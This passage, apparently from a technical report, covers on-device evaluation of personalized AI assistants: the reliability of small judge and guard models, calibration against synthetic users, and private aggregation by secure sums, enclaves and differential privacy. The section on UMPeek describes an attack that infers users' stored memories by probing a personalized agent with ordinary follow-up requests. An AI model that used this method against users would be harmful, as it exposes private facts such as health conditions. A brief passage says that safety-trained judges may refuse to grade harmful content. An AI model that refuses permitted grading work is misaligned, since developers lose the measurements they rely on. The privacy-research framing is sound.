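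*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge was given a question, the correct answer and a model's attempt, and decided whether the attempt was right. The best 14-billion-parameter model agreed with the true verdict 89.6% of the time, and the best model under 5 billion did so 88.2% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly below that size. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 67.9% when it answered at once and 76.4% when it reasoned first, which uses far more battery. These judges were given the correct answers, and the true verdicts came from a program, so the program was the better grader.

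Without an answer key, the same judges did much worse. Phi-4, the most accurate at marking answers right or wrong, had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the scores that much larger models gave to open-ended conversations. The highest correlation for any small judge was 0.57. These tests ran on GPUs, and no published study seems to have measured a judge on a phone or in an enclave.

Running a judge several times doesn't reveal this kind of error, so a device that reports its judge's consistency doesn't show whether the scores are right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two local judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 92.3% and 97.3% of answers, but their scores correlated with those of nine human raters at only 0.34 and 0.275. Both were too generous, by about 10 and 23 points out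 of 100. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to modern assistants.

Safety grading has its own small models, called guards, which label requests or answers as safe or harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that, by its developers' figures, wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless requests and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. Grading answers, which is the task here, is harder. In a robustness test on answers in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also from a guard's developers, Llama Guard 3 1B missed 51% of the harmful answers and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, flagged only 5% of harmless answers but missed 69% of harmful ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safety judges on Chinese answers to disguised requests, and none had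 both the fewest misses and the fewest false flags.

Larger judges generally do better, but their average accuracy hides weaker results on ambiguous items, which a person would normally read. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right about 96% to 97% of the time overall but only 60% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. Using a panel of judges does not reliably solve this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which several small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge, but Laddha and colleagues gained only 0.06 points by letting three judges vote. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) warns that models with strong safety training may decline to grade harmful content at all, so a device should report how many items went ungraded.

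### What the judge should see

Grading errors cancel out of D only if they are equally common in both runs. A judge that has access to Marta's memories in only one run will probably make different errors in each.

The closest evidence comes from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), in which five guard models graded the same answers twice, once with only the user's request and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added, like those a retrieval system would supply. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. Of 150 changes the team checked by hand, 64% turned a right verdict into a wrong one, mostly by missing harm that the guard had caught before. One passage had almost as much effect as ten. Asking the guard to reason harder, or warning it about the extra text, helped only slightly.

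*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The 13 safety judges it tested mostly ignored irrelevant context and rarely moved away from what they had learned in training. The two results can be reconciled. Overall accuracy did not drop in that study, but accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. The irrelevant context was also shuffled at random, while an assistant retrieves memories because they resemble the request. In the Wikipedia experiment, random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for four of the five guards when they graded answers.

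Memories can also contain claims that a judge should not trust. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where a model adopts a user's clearly wrong opinion because a stored memory describes the user as an expert. A judge is also a language model and can be misled in a similar way. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but the one that had also received a false "expert" warning still marked the run as failed. If Marta's notes said that she was a pharmacist, a judge might well pass an answer about drug doses that it would otherwise flag.

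The simplest protection is to give the judge only the request and the answer, and hide which run the answer came from. Apple did something similar when it kept the personalized vocabulary out of its confidence model. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how companion apps use memory, hid the condition labels from its two judges. The blinding is imperfect, because an answer that mentions Marta's clients obviously came from the run with memories.

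Each answer should also get a new conversation with the judge. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments and found that earlier verdicts in the same conversation shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and roughly twice that on items where the model was unsure. Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty. A laptop that graded all the answers written with memories in one conversation could therefore create a difference between the runs.

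Some questions can't be graded blind, because a judge can't tell whether a stored preference distorted a factual answer unless it knows the preference. For this reason, the judges in MemSyco-Bench, a benchmark that *Memadapter* (2026) uses, receive the relevant memory. For these questions, the device could grade the memory-free answer twice, once with the judge seeing the memories and once without. Any change in the verdict must come from the judge, since the answer is the same. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a similar method to separate changes in the answers from changes in the judging for groups of agents that see each other's answers.

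### Calibrating the judge on invented users

Nobody may read Marta's transcripts, so a developer can check the judge on synthetic users, whose transcripts anyone may read. The developer gives these users a year of memories, runs the whole test on them with the same judge and settings, and has people label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) shows that synthetic conversations are easy to produce. It had synthetic personas talk to the companion app Replika and used 100 hand-labelled samples to guide GPT-5 in labelling the rest.

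The human labels give two numbers for the judge. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true share of harmful answers is θ, the judge will flag a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where the first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

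θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The developer has to work out q₀ and q₁ separately for answers with and without memories. In the May 2026 study, the judge missed no harmful answers but falsely flagged 4.5% of safe answers without memory and 16.5% with it. If 5% of answers were truly harmful in both runs, a device using a judge with those error rates would flag 9.3% without memory and 20.7% with it, and D would show a rise of 11.4 points although the true rate had not changed. Correcting each run with its own error rates brings both back to 5%.

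*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero. With the figures above for Llama Guard 3 1B, the denominator is 0.31, so any error in the flagged share more than triples. The calibration set also has to be large. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the same correction with 48 human-checked answers per condition and concluded that this was too few for a precise result.

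More labels don't help if invented users differ from real ones in ways that affect the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that safety judges become unreliable when the answers differ from those used to validate them. Apple's cleaned-up central set was a mild case of the same problem. Real memories contain more typing errors, mixed languages, pasted contracts and private jokes than invented ones will.

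The developer could check the judge without revealing any transcript by mixing answers that people have already labelled into its queue on each laptop. The device would then report how often the judge graded them correctly. This would catch a judge that runs badly on real machines or grades differently when it sees real memories. It would not show how the judge handles answers that Marta's own instance writes, so the developer would still benefit from a small group of volunteers who agree to share their transcripts.

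### When the harm is rare

Suppose devices grade 100,000 answers, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers flags 999 of the other 99,900. Even if it also catches all 100 harmful answers, the aggregate report shows 1,099 flags, about ten false ones for each true one.

In a laboratory, someone would read the 1,099 flagged answers and discard the 999 false flags. When the answers stay on users' devices, the developer can only apply the correction, which gives the correct rate of 0.1% if the false-flag rate is exactly 1%. If the false-flag rate is 1% on invented users but 1.1% on real devices, the corrected figure is 0.2%, twice the true rate. Measuring the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a point would require people to label about 38,000 harmless answers by hand.

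## Combining results without seeing individual ones

When Marta's laptop finishes grading, it holds her D and the item scores behind it. D reveals something about her notes because it measures how much they change the answers. Sending these numbers to a server therefore carries some privacy risk, though it looks much safer than sending the notes themselves.

If Marta's D on a set of chemistry items is 40 points, she has probably stored something about chemistry. A dishonest tester could write items to extract particular facts, such as one that asks for a cake recipe and awards the point only if the recipe contains no sugar. If the assistant earned that point with her memories but not without them, the result would suggest that her memories indicate she is diabetic.

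### What an outsider can learn from ordinary answers

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this kind of inference can go when the attacker has no access to the user's account or memories and sends only ordinary requests. The attacker could be a travel company that the assistant contacts on the user's behalf.

The attack, called UMPeek, looks for choices the assistant makes that the request didn't specify. Suppose somebody asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant recommends vegetarian places. The attacker guesses that the user is vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the assistant makes the same choice. The attacker then changes the task, for example by asking the assistant to arrange catering, and drops the guess if the assistant orders meat.

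The researchers ran UMPeek on four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests per user. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an attack finds more of the stored facts and makes up fewer false ones. UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. UMPeek's score depended mostly on its choice of follow-ups. On a smaller balanced sample it scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281.

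The team also attacked commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with only three requests per user. UMPeek averaged 0.500 against 0.180 for the best rival, although each service had only 20 test cases and the margins of error overlapped for Google's. With OpenClaw, the first answer revealed the stored preference in all 25 cases. These figures don't show how much of a real memory would leak, because the histories were synthetic and the team tested only facts it knew the system had kept.

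The most effective of the three defences that Li and colleagues tried compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without personalization, and withholds answers once the total difference gets too large. This cut the average F1 to 0.187 but also made the assistant less useful. D makes the same comparison, so a federated test collects the signal that the attacker is looking for. A single D probably reveals little, because a score is much coarser than a full answer, but the study did not test scores. Item scores from repeated rounds of testing would reveal more.

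### What "only aggregates" has meant

The early systems sent individual scores to a server. In Google's keyboard study, each phone uploaded its results, and Wang and colleagues built the histograms centrally. Apple also collected individual results in a central database, after removing IP addresses and other identifiers. Paulik and colleagues considered this a small risk, because a few evaluation metrics reveal much less than the large model updates that devices send in federated learning.

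There are three main designs:

- **Identifier removal.** The device sends a readable score, and the server deletes whatever links it to a person.
- **Secure aggregation.** The device sends a scrambled score, and the server can recover only the sum of many scores.
- **Enclave upload.** The device sends encrypted data that only approved software inside an enclave can decrypt, and that software releases only statistics.

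Removing identifiers is the most convenient method for the developer, who can draw any histogram afterwards and investigate unusual scores. But the server receives every individual score, and a score that arrives with a language, an app version and a memory size may match only one person.

Google's Mayfly system is similar to this design but stricter. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that adds up reports in its working memory as they arrive and never stores an individual one. Google used the system to estimate transport emissions from the location data of more than 500 million devices. Mayfly does not use enclaves, so its privacy depends on no administrator looking into the server's memory.

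### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation removes the need for that assumption. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a version in which each pair of devices agrees on a random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its score and the other subtracts it. Suppose Marta, her neighbour and a third user have D values of 12, 3 and 5. Every sum is brought into the range 0 to 999 by adding or subtracting thousands, so 1,131 becomes 131 and −1,111 becomes 889.

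| Device | D | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 12 | +417 (with neighbour), +250 (with third user) | 679 |
| Neighbour | 3 | −417 (with Marta), +866 (with third user) | 452 |
| Third user | 5 | −250 (with Marta), −866 (with neighbour) | 889 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 2,020, which becomes 20 |

The server learns the total, 20. Marta's 679 reveals nothing by itself, because any score could produce 679 with suitable masks. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the general rule, in which device i sends

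y_i = x_i + Σ_{j>i} m_ij − Σ_{j<i} m_ji

where x_i is its score and m_ij is the mask that devices i and j share. The devices don't send each other whole masks. Each pair agrees on a short secret and generates the mask from it.

The protocol also has to cope with devices that drop out. If the third user's laptop goes offline before sending its number, the other two numbers add up to 131 instead of 15, because the masks 250 and 866 no longer cancel. Each device therefore gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance, and the server asks the remaining devices for the pieces it needs to rebuild the missing masks. But if the laptop was only slow and its 889 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can work out that the third user's score is 5.

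For this reason, each device also adds a private mask. The server may ask the other devices for pieces of a device's shared secrets or of its private mask, but honest devices never release both for the same device. They also release no pieces unless more than half of the original group is still taking part.

The protocol is hard to run with large groups. With 10,000 devices there are almost 50 million pairs of devices, and every phone has to stay reachable through several rounds of messages. Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation, but according to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), the need to stay online has limited its use. The protocol can also only add, so each device has to grade its own answers first.

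### Google's enclave system of 2025

An enclave can do more than add results, because the program inside it works on readable data and can be a language model that reads text. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even an administrator with full rights over the machine should be unable to read the data or change the program. The hardware also signs a statement of which program is running, called a remote attestation, which a phone can check before it uploads anything.

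*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google built such a system for Recorder, an app on Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The system includes only users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

Phones encrypt their transcripts before upload with a public key from a key service that runs in its own enclave. Only this service holds the matching decryption keys, so Google's other machines can store and move the uploads but can't open them. The service also tracks how much the approved programs have used the data, so an analyst can't repeat a query until the noise averages out. It keeps this record in the same memory as the keys, so an operator who restarted the service to wipe the record would destroy the keys too.

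Each upload carries an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, their order, their privacy settings and how many times they may use the upload. The key service gives decryption keys only to enclaves whose software matches the policy. A phone therefore only has to verify the key service, which checks the other programs.

The policy lets Google freely change the question that the language model answers about each upload, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is. In a test of Marta's assistant, such a policy would protect her data but would not prove to an assessor that the enclave used the agreed grading criteria.

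Before uploading, the phone also checks that the key service's software and the access policy appear in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. This stops Google from giving one phone a strict policy and another a loose one. The software is open source, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the result with the log.

Inside an enclave, a small Gemma model then reads the uploads one at a time, and the software resets the model after each. In Recorder, the model sorts transcripts into topics. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon) gives the example of a voice note containing a name, an insurance policy number and an address, from which the model extracts only the category "Reminder". According to Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the model can also grade the phone's own summaries for accuracy.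 This grading is close to what a federated test would need.

The model is small, though. Tandon reports that production runs use Gemma 3 4B (about 4 billion parameters) on ordinary processors and handle around 100,000 inputs at a time. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, judges of that size did poorly on open-ended answers. Google plans to add graphics processors to run models with more than 20 billion parameters.

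In the last step, a program limits how much each upload can contribute, sums the categories and adds random noise to the totals. Only these totals leave the enclave. Without noise, an aggregate result can still expose one person. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, an attacker mixes Alice's encrypted upload with 99 invented ones, 82 for people in one group and 17 for people in two. The 83rd-lowest value is then Alice's, so it shows whether she belongs to a second group, which she might prefer to hide. Secure aggregation without noise has the same weakness, since a server that invented every device except Marta's could subtract the invented scores from the sum to get hers.

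### Encryption inside the enclave

Google's 2025 system still relies on the hardware. Cheu and colleagues say it does not yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of encrypted data, a program's timing or its pattern of memory reads. Tandon's slides mention known attacks on current enclave hardware, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more.

The solution that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 keeps each report encrypted even inside the enclave. Each device sends its encrypted report in one message. The server adds up the reports without decrypting them to get an encrypted total that only a combined key can open. The real method uses lattice-based encryption, but simple addition shows the idea. If the three devices have scores of 12, 3 and 5 and secret keys of 341, 790 and 602, they send 353, 793 and 607. These add up to 753 and the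 keys add up to 733 (dropping thousands again), so the total score is 753 − 733 = 20.

Small committees of user devices hold the hints needed to decrypt the total, and no single device holds a whole decryption key. The decrypted total already includes the noise. The enclave is needed only to prove that the server runs the published code, and an attacker who broke into it would find only encrypted reports.

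The description matches Willow, a protocol by Bell-Clark and colleagues (CRYPTO 2025), though "one message" is true for most devices but not all. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a competing method, points out that Willow's committee has two rounds of set-up and two of decryption, and that separate verifiers have to check the server. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, including Gascón and Raykova, 2026) identifies and closes a gap in Willow's security proof. It also reduces the work of checking, so that a verifier can confirm a sum over 8 million devices in under a second. Google's announcement does not say whether its service includes these changes.

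The first planned use that Gascón and Raykova describe is a safety measurement for SafetyCore, an Android system service that supports on-device features for protecting users from unwanted content. Google wants to know how often its classifiers catch real threats, without seeing the content that triggered them. The announcement doesn't explain how a phone would determine whether a warning was right, the same problem that Marta's laptop has with grading.

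SafetyCore would be the nearest precedent for a federated safety test, but it measures a detector rather than what a personalized assistant can do. A test using the one-message protocol would also have to grade answers on the device with a small judge, because individual answers can't be read anywhere else.

### Does an encrypted upload count as exporting the memory?

The answer depends partly on what the device sends and partly on what would have to go wrong before somebody could read it.

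| Design | What leaves the device | How an operator could read one person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier removal | Readable score | Look at the incoming reports |
| Mayfly | Readable report, held briefly | Look into the server's memory |
| Secure aggregation | Masked score | Collude with enough other devices, or invent them |
| Enclave upload | Encrypted transcripts or scores | Defeat the enclave |
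| One-message protocol | Encrypted score | Defeat the encryption or collude with enough of the committee |

On one view, memory sent to an enclave has not been exported if nobody else can read it, so the enclave works like an extension of the user's own phone. Lagzdin and Ramage argue that no person can see data from an individual device and that no program outside the approved steps can process it. Outsiders can check the software, which they can't do with most company promises.

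The argument for the opposite answer is that a copy now exists on a machine Marta does not control. Its secrecy depends on the hardware and on the chip maker and the operator not working together, which Cheu and colleagues state as an assumption. The decryption keys expire, but outsiders cannot verify that the key service enforces this. If somebody finds a new flaw next month, Marta cannot take the copy back.

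Google's own practice fits the second answer better. It asks Recorder users to opt in before their transcripts go to an enclave. For SafetyCore, it has promised that user content stays on the device and plans to send only metadata about how well the classifiers work, even though it already has an enclave system that can read content.

Uploading Marta's memories or her assistant's answers to an enclave exports them, even if nobody ever reads them. A developer who has promised that memories never leave the device should not do this without asking. If only D leaves the device, under the one-message protocol, the memories stay there and can fairly be described as "not exported".

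### Which statistics a server can build from sums

Secure aggregation and the one-message protocol give the server only sums, so the developer has to decide which sums will answer its question. A mean is easy to compute because each device can send its D and the server can divide the total by the number of devices. Other statistics come out wrong if the server averages the values from each device.

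Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, measured the errors caused by averaging. They split datasets among four participants and compared the averaged results with a calculation on the pooled data. Accuracy was the same both ways, but F1 differed. Weighted precision, another measure of classification quality, was off by as much as 0.39 on one image dataset. R², which measures how well a model predicts a quantity, was off by up to 0.26 on solar-power data. The errors grew as the participants' individual results diverged.

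Their method breaks a metric into parts that add up correctly across participants:

A(all participants) = A(1) + A(2) + … + A(P)

The server adds up the parts, then calculates the metric once from the totals. For F1, the parts are counts of right and wrong predictions in each class. R² needs an extra round, in which the server calculates the overall mean and sends it to every participant.

The same problem arises with refusals. Suppose that Marta's assistant refuses 18 of 20 items and solves the other 2, while her neighbour's assistant attempts 18 and solves 9. Their success rates on attempted items are 100% and 50%, which average 75%. If each device instead sends the number of items solved and the number attempted, the server gets 11 solved out of 20 attempted, or 55%. Either figure can be useful, but the report has to state which one it gives, because the first is an average over instances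 and the second an average over attempts.

Stricker and colleagues prove that their method matches a central test, assuming every participant runs the same fixed model. Personalized instances differ from one another, so their counts can still be summed, but the totals don't match a central test of any single model. The method has no privacy protection of its own, and a participant's counts can reveal a lot about its data, so the developer would need to combine the method with secure aggregation or an enclave.

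### Fifty extreme instances among 10,000

Suppose that memories make each of 10,000 instances 0.5 points better at a dangerous task. In another population of 10,000, they make 50 instances 100 points better and the rest no better at all. The mean rise is 0.5 points in both:

10,000 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.5

50 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.5

In the first population, the memories hardly matter. In the second, 50 people have an assistant that can do something the base model can't.

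The devices could also send D², which would let the server calculate the standard deviation. That is 0 in the first population and about 7 in the second, so it would distinguish the two. But a population in which half of the instances rose by about 7.5 points and the other half fell by about 6.5 would have the same mean and standard deviation as the second, with no extreme instances. To count the extreme instances, the server needs a histogram or a threshold count.

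A device can contribute to a histogram without revealing its score. The developer fixes the bands in advance, for example below 0, 0 to 19, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. Marta's laptop, with a D of 12, sends (0, 1, 0, 0) through secure aggregation, and the server adds each position separately. The first population gives (0, 10,000, 0, 0) and the second gives (0, 9,950, 0, 50). A threshold count keeps only the last position, so each device reports only whether its D reached 50.

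The server can estimate a median from the bands, but it can't find the highest score. If an assessor later wants to know how many instances rose by more than 30 points, the devices have to run the test again or at least send new reports. A separate histogram for each memory size and each app version would let assessors answer more questions, but each cell would hold fewer instances, and noise affects small counts most.

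In Google's 2025 system, a mean can lose the extreme cases altogether. If an analyst doesn't limit how much one upload can add to a sum, the system uses its estimate of the 83rd percentile of the contributions as the limit. In the second population, more than 99% of instances have a rise of zero, so the limit would be about zero and would reduce the 50 large rises to about zero too. The analyst could instead set the limit at 100 by hand. A histogram avoids the problem because every device adds exactly one to a band.

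The threshold also has to be high enough to exclude most chance results. With the noisy 20-item test from the earlier example, a threshold of 20 points would count about 750 harmless instances among 10,000, or 15 for each of the 50 that matter. At a threshold of 50 points, the count would include fewer than one harmless instance on average, but it would miss most instances whose true rise is 30 points.

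## Differential privacy and what its noise hides

Even with secure aggregation, exact counts can reveal one person's result. If only Marta's laptop joins between two counts, and the number of instances above the threshold rises from 50 to 51, anyone who sees both counts knows that hers is above it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to each total.

The noise hardly affects an average over 100,000 instances, but it can hide a count of one or two. In a test for dangerous capabilities, those may be the instances the assessor is looking for.

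### The definition

Take two sets of reports that are the same except that one includes Marta's report and the other doesn't. A procedure for publishing statistics is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely with one set as with the other. In symbols,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

where M is the procedure, X and X′ are the two sets of reports, and S is any group of possible results. The inequality must also hold with X and X′ swapped. As Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, explain, the guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows. It protects Marta even from someone who has every other user's result.

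ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two likelihoods. At ε = 1, a result can be at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely with Marta's report as without it. This also limits what an observer can conclude about her. If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that Marta's instance is above the threshold, a report with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 2.7%. The maximum is 17% at ε = 3 and 60% at ε = 5.

The number δ (delta) allows a small exception to the ratio, typically one in a million or less. The basic method for counts works with δ = 0, but a small δ helps when a developer publishes many reports.

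The guarantee also still holds after any later calculation on the published result, a property that *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) calls post-processing. The server can round a noisy count of −2 up to zero, or chart it, without weakening Marta's privacy.

### Noise for a count

The noise has to be large enough to mask the most that one person can change the statistic. This maximum change is the statistic's sensitivity, written Δ. For a count of instances above a threshold, Δ is 1, because Marta's report adds either 0 or 1 to the count.

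The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides:

f(x) = (ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|x|/Δ)

Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. For a count at ε = 1, that is 1.4 instances, and the noise stays within three instances 95% of the time. The mechanism satisfies differential privacy because one extra instance shifts the probability curve of the published count by one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, a published count of 51.3 could have come from a true count of 50 or 51, and neither is more than 2.72 times as likely as the other to have produced it.

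The noise does not grow with the number of instances, so it distorts the results of a larger test less. A histogram needs no more noise in each band than a single count does, because each device adds to only one band. The noise also has little effect on means in a large test. If the software limits every D to between −100 and 100, one instance can move the sum by up to 100 points, and the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 141. Over 10,000 instances, that is 0.014 points on the mean, far too little to obscure the average rise of 0.5 in the earlier example with fifty extreme instances.

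The developer does need to fix the threshold in advance. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2015) studied a definition that depends on the other data, in which a record is an outlier if fewer than k others lie within a set distance of it. Removing one person can then turn several neighbours into outliers. On a single scale such as D, the sensitivity is 2k + 1, or 21 when k = 10, which raises the noise at ε = 1 from 1.4 instances to about 30. Okada and colleagues reduced the noise by fitting it to the data at hand, where the worst case is usually absent, but a fixed threshold avoids the problem.

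### Where to add the noise

With central noise, a server or an enclave computes the exact total and adds noise to it once, as Google's enclave system for Recorder does. Users have to trust whoever holds the exact total, or the hardware that protects it.

Local noise needs no such trust, because each device changes its own report before sending it. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all collected usage data this way. The simplest version is randomized response. Marta's laptop answers the question "is D above the threshold?" truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If the server receives "yes" from a share r of the devices, it estimates the true share as

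θ = (r − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27)

The developer applies the same correction to an unreliable judge, in this case one that is right 73% of the time for both harmful and harmless answers.

Distributed noise is a compromise between the two. Each device adds a tiny amount, and secure aggregation reveals only the total, which contains as much noise as a central server would have added. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) describes how to split the noise: each device draws two random numbers from a gamma distribution and adds their difference, and these differences sum to Laplace noise. Among 100,000 devices at ε = 1, Marta's share has a standard deviation of about 0.004 instances. That would not protect her if her own number leaked, so the method relies on secure aggregation to keep it hidden. If a fifth of the devices drop out, the total loses a fifth of its planned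 variance, so every device has to add some extra noise in advance.

Suppose a test covers 100,000 instances, of which 0.1% (100) are above the threshold, and ε = 1. The tested instances are a sample of all instances in use, so even an exact count has a sampling error:

√(0.001 × 0.999 / 100,000) = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

Central noise adds

√2 / 100,000 = 0.000014, or 0.0014 points

For local noise, the variance that each device contributes under randomized response is e^ε / (e^ε − 1)², which is 0.92 at ε = 1. The error in the estimated share is therefore

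√(0.92 / 100,000) = 0.003, or 0.30 points

| Source of error | In instances | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10 | 0.01 |
| Central or distributed noise | 1.4 | 0.0014 |
| Local noise | 303 | 0.30 |

Central noise is about a seventh of the sampling error, so it would barely affect the result. Local noise is three times the rate the test is meant to measure. Under randomized response, about 26,940 devices would answer "yes", compared with 26,894 if no instance were above the threshold. This difference of 46 is small compared with the random variation of 140. The developer would need more than 8 million devices to reduce the local error to a third of the true rate.

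### Why the published results look better

The comparison comes from Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*. Working at Meta, they considered a classifier, such as a spam filter, whose labelled test examples are spread over M devices. They asked how accurately a server could compute the classifier's precision, recall and accuracy. Earlier papers had studied similar questions for central noise and for local noise, but Cormode and Markov put three privacy models side by side and proved error bounds for each:

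- With secure aggregation and no noise, the error is zero.
- With distributed noise, it shrinks in proportion to 1/(εM).
- With local noise, it shrinks in proportion to 1/(ε√M).

Using ten times as many devices cuts the error by a factor of ten under distributed differential privacy, but only by a factor of about three under local differential privacy.

They also ran experiments on three public datasets of 600,000 to a million rows, where local noise looked usable. For example, the error with local noise was below 0.005 for the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. That is small enough to show whether a new classifier beats the old one by 0.01.

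The difference arises because the simplified bounds assume that positives make up a sizeable share of the data. Recall is the share of positives that the classifier catches, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Its error under local noise is proportional to √M / (εP), where M is the number of devices and P is the number of positives. With 100,000 devices, 100 positives and ε = 1, this expression is about 3, which is larger than the entire range of recall. Results from balanced data are therefore a poor guide to searches for rare, dangerous instances.

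Xu and Cormode extended the work to whole curves, which show how many false alarms a classifier raises at each level of sensitivity. Their error bound contains the term 1/(n⁺ε), where n⁺ is the number of positive examples, so adding millions of harmless examples doesn't shrink that term. The measured errors stayed low at ε = 1 and below, but positives made up at least a tenth of each dataset. A separate experiment with much rarer positives used secure aggregation without noise, so it didn't test the case that matters here, which is rare positives with noise added.

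Asking for a whole curve also requires more noise or a larger ε than asking for one count. Barczewski, Mawass and Ramon (2025) acknowledge this about their own method for releasing complete distributions in *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions*. In Xu and Cormode's method, each device reports its score in a series of histograms, from coarse to fine. Their recommended settings for 1,024 points on the curve use 12 layers. Each layer gets only a twelfth of ε, so each band has twelve times as much noise. An assessor who wants to know how many instances rose by more than 50 points will get a less noisy answer by asking for that count alone.

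### A count every week

Models and memories change, so a developer will want to repeat the test. Every report that includes Marta can reveal a little more about her. In the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so two reports at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 2.

To keep the total for a year at ε = 1, the developer can give each of 52 weekly counts ε = 1/52. The noise in each weekly count then has a standard deviation of √2 × 52, or about 74 instances, compared with 1.4 for a single annual count. The difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of 104, so the noise could hide a one-week doubling of extreme instances from 100 to 200 in the fleet of 100,000.

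Simple addition assumes the worst, namely that every report gives an observer the strongest possible evidence about Marta and that all of it points the same way. Since the noise is independent from week to week, this is extremely unlikely, and a small δ lets the developer disregard such cases. Kairouz and colleagues start from an earlier rule for k reports:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

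When each ε is small, the second term dominates and the total grows with the square root of k. Kairouz and colleagues then derived the exact limit for k reports, which an analysis can improve only by using more information about the mechanism than its ε and δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) does this by describing each report with a curve of the error rates that an observer would face and combining the curves, an approach that suits normally distributed noise.

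For 52 weekly counts, a yearly total of ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the formulas give these results:

| Accounting method | Standard deviation of weekly noise (instances) |
|---|---|
| Adding the ε values (δ = 0) | 74 |
| Earlier rule | 56 |
| Exact limit | 42 |
| Normal noise with combined curves | 30 |

Kairouz and colleagues concluded that Gaussian noise has no special advantage when many reports accumulate, but in this example it still beats Laplace noise by a factor of about 1.4.

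Better accounting more than halves the noise, to 30 instances, but that is still over twenty times the noise of one annual count. Testing less often reduces it further. Four counts a year need noise of only 5.7 instances each, even when their privacy losses are simply added. Testing a different fifty-second of the fleet each week doesn't help, although each device then reports only once a year. Each weekly count would have noise of 1.4 but cover only about 1,900 instances, and scaling it up to the whole fleet would multiply the noise by 52, back to 74.

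### What the guarantee covers

These calculations assume that ε protects Marta as a person for a whole year, but the definition does not require that. The sets X and X′ differ by one privacy unit, and the developer decides whether that unit is an upload, a user or a whole company.

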